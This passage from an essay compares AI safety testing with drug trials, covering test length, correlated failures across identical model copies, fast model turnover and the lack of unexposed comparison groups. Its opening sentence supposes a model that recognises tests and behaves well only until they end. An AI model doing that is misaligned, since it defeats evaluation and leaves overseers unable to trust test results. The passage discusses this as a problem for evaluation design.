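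A longer test doesn't necessarily help if the model recognises tests and behaves well until they end. In that case, *F*(T) is zero for every test length the model can recognise. Inspecting the model's internals, or making tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, would help more than another 60 days of testing.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

In some respects AI is easier to test than a drug. Every copy of a model starts out identical, whereas patients differ in age, genes and diet. Testers can also return a model to an earlier state and rerun a situation with one detail changed, which no doctor can do with a patient.

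But identical copies also make the statistics less reliable. The rule of three assumes that each patient is independent evidence, but a million runs of one model may all share a weakness that appears only under a condition the test didn't include. When that condition arises, every copy may fail on the same day. Drug injuries usually occur one patient at a time, so doctors can use the first cases to protect later patients. Follow-up after release works for AI harms that also occur one at a time, such as bad medical advice, but not for harms whose first case is a catastrophe.

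Drugs also stay the same for decades, so a finding from year 20 still applies to the pill on sale. Developers replace AI models within months and change the models' tools and instructions even sooner. By the end of a five-year study, nobody would still be using the model that was tested. The findings could still be useful if later models shared the cause of the harm, but researchers would have to show that they did.

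Finally, follow-up needs people who weren't exposed. Herbst and colleagues had 32 mothers who hadn't taken DES, and APPROVe had a placebo group. Once nearly every school and office uses AI, it will be hard to tell its slow effects from other changes in the same years. Schools that adopt a system at different times, preferably in random order, would provide a comparison for a while, but someone has to arrange this before the system is everywhere.
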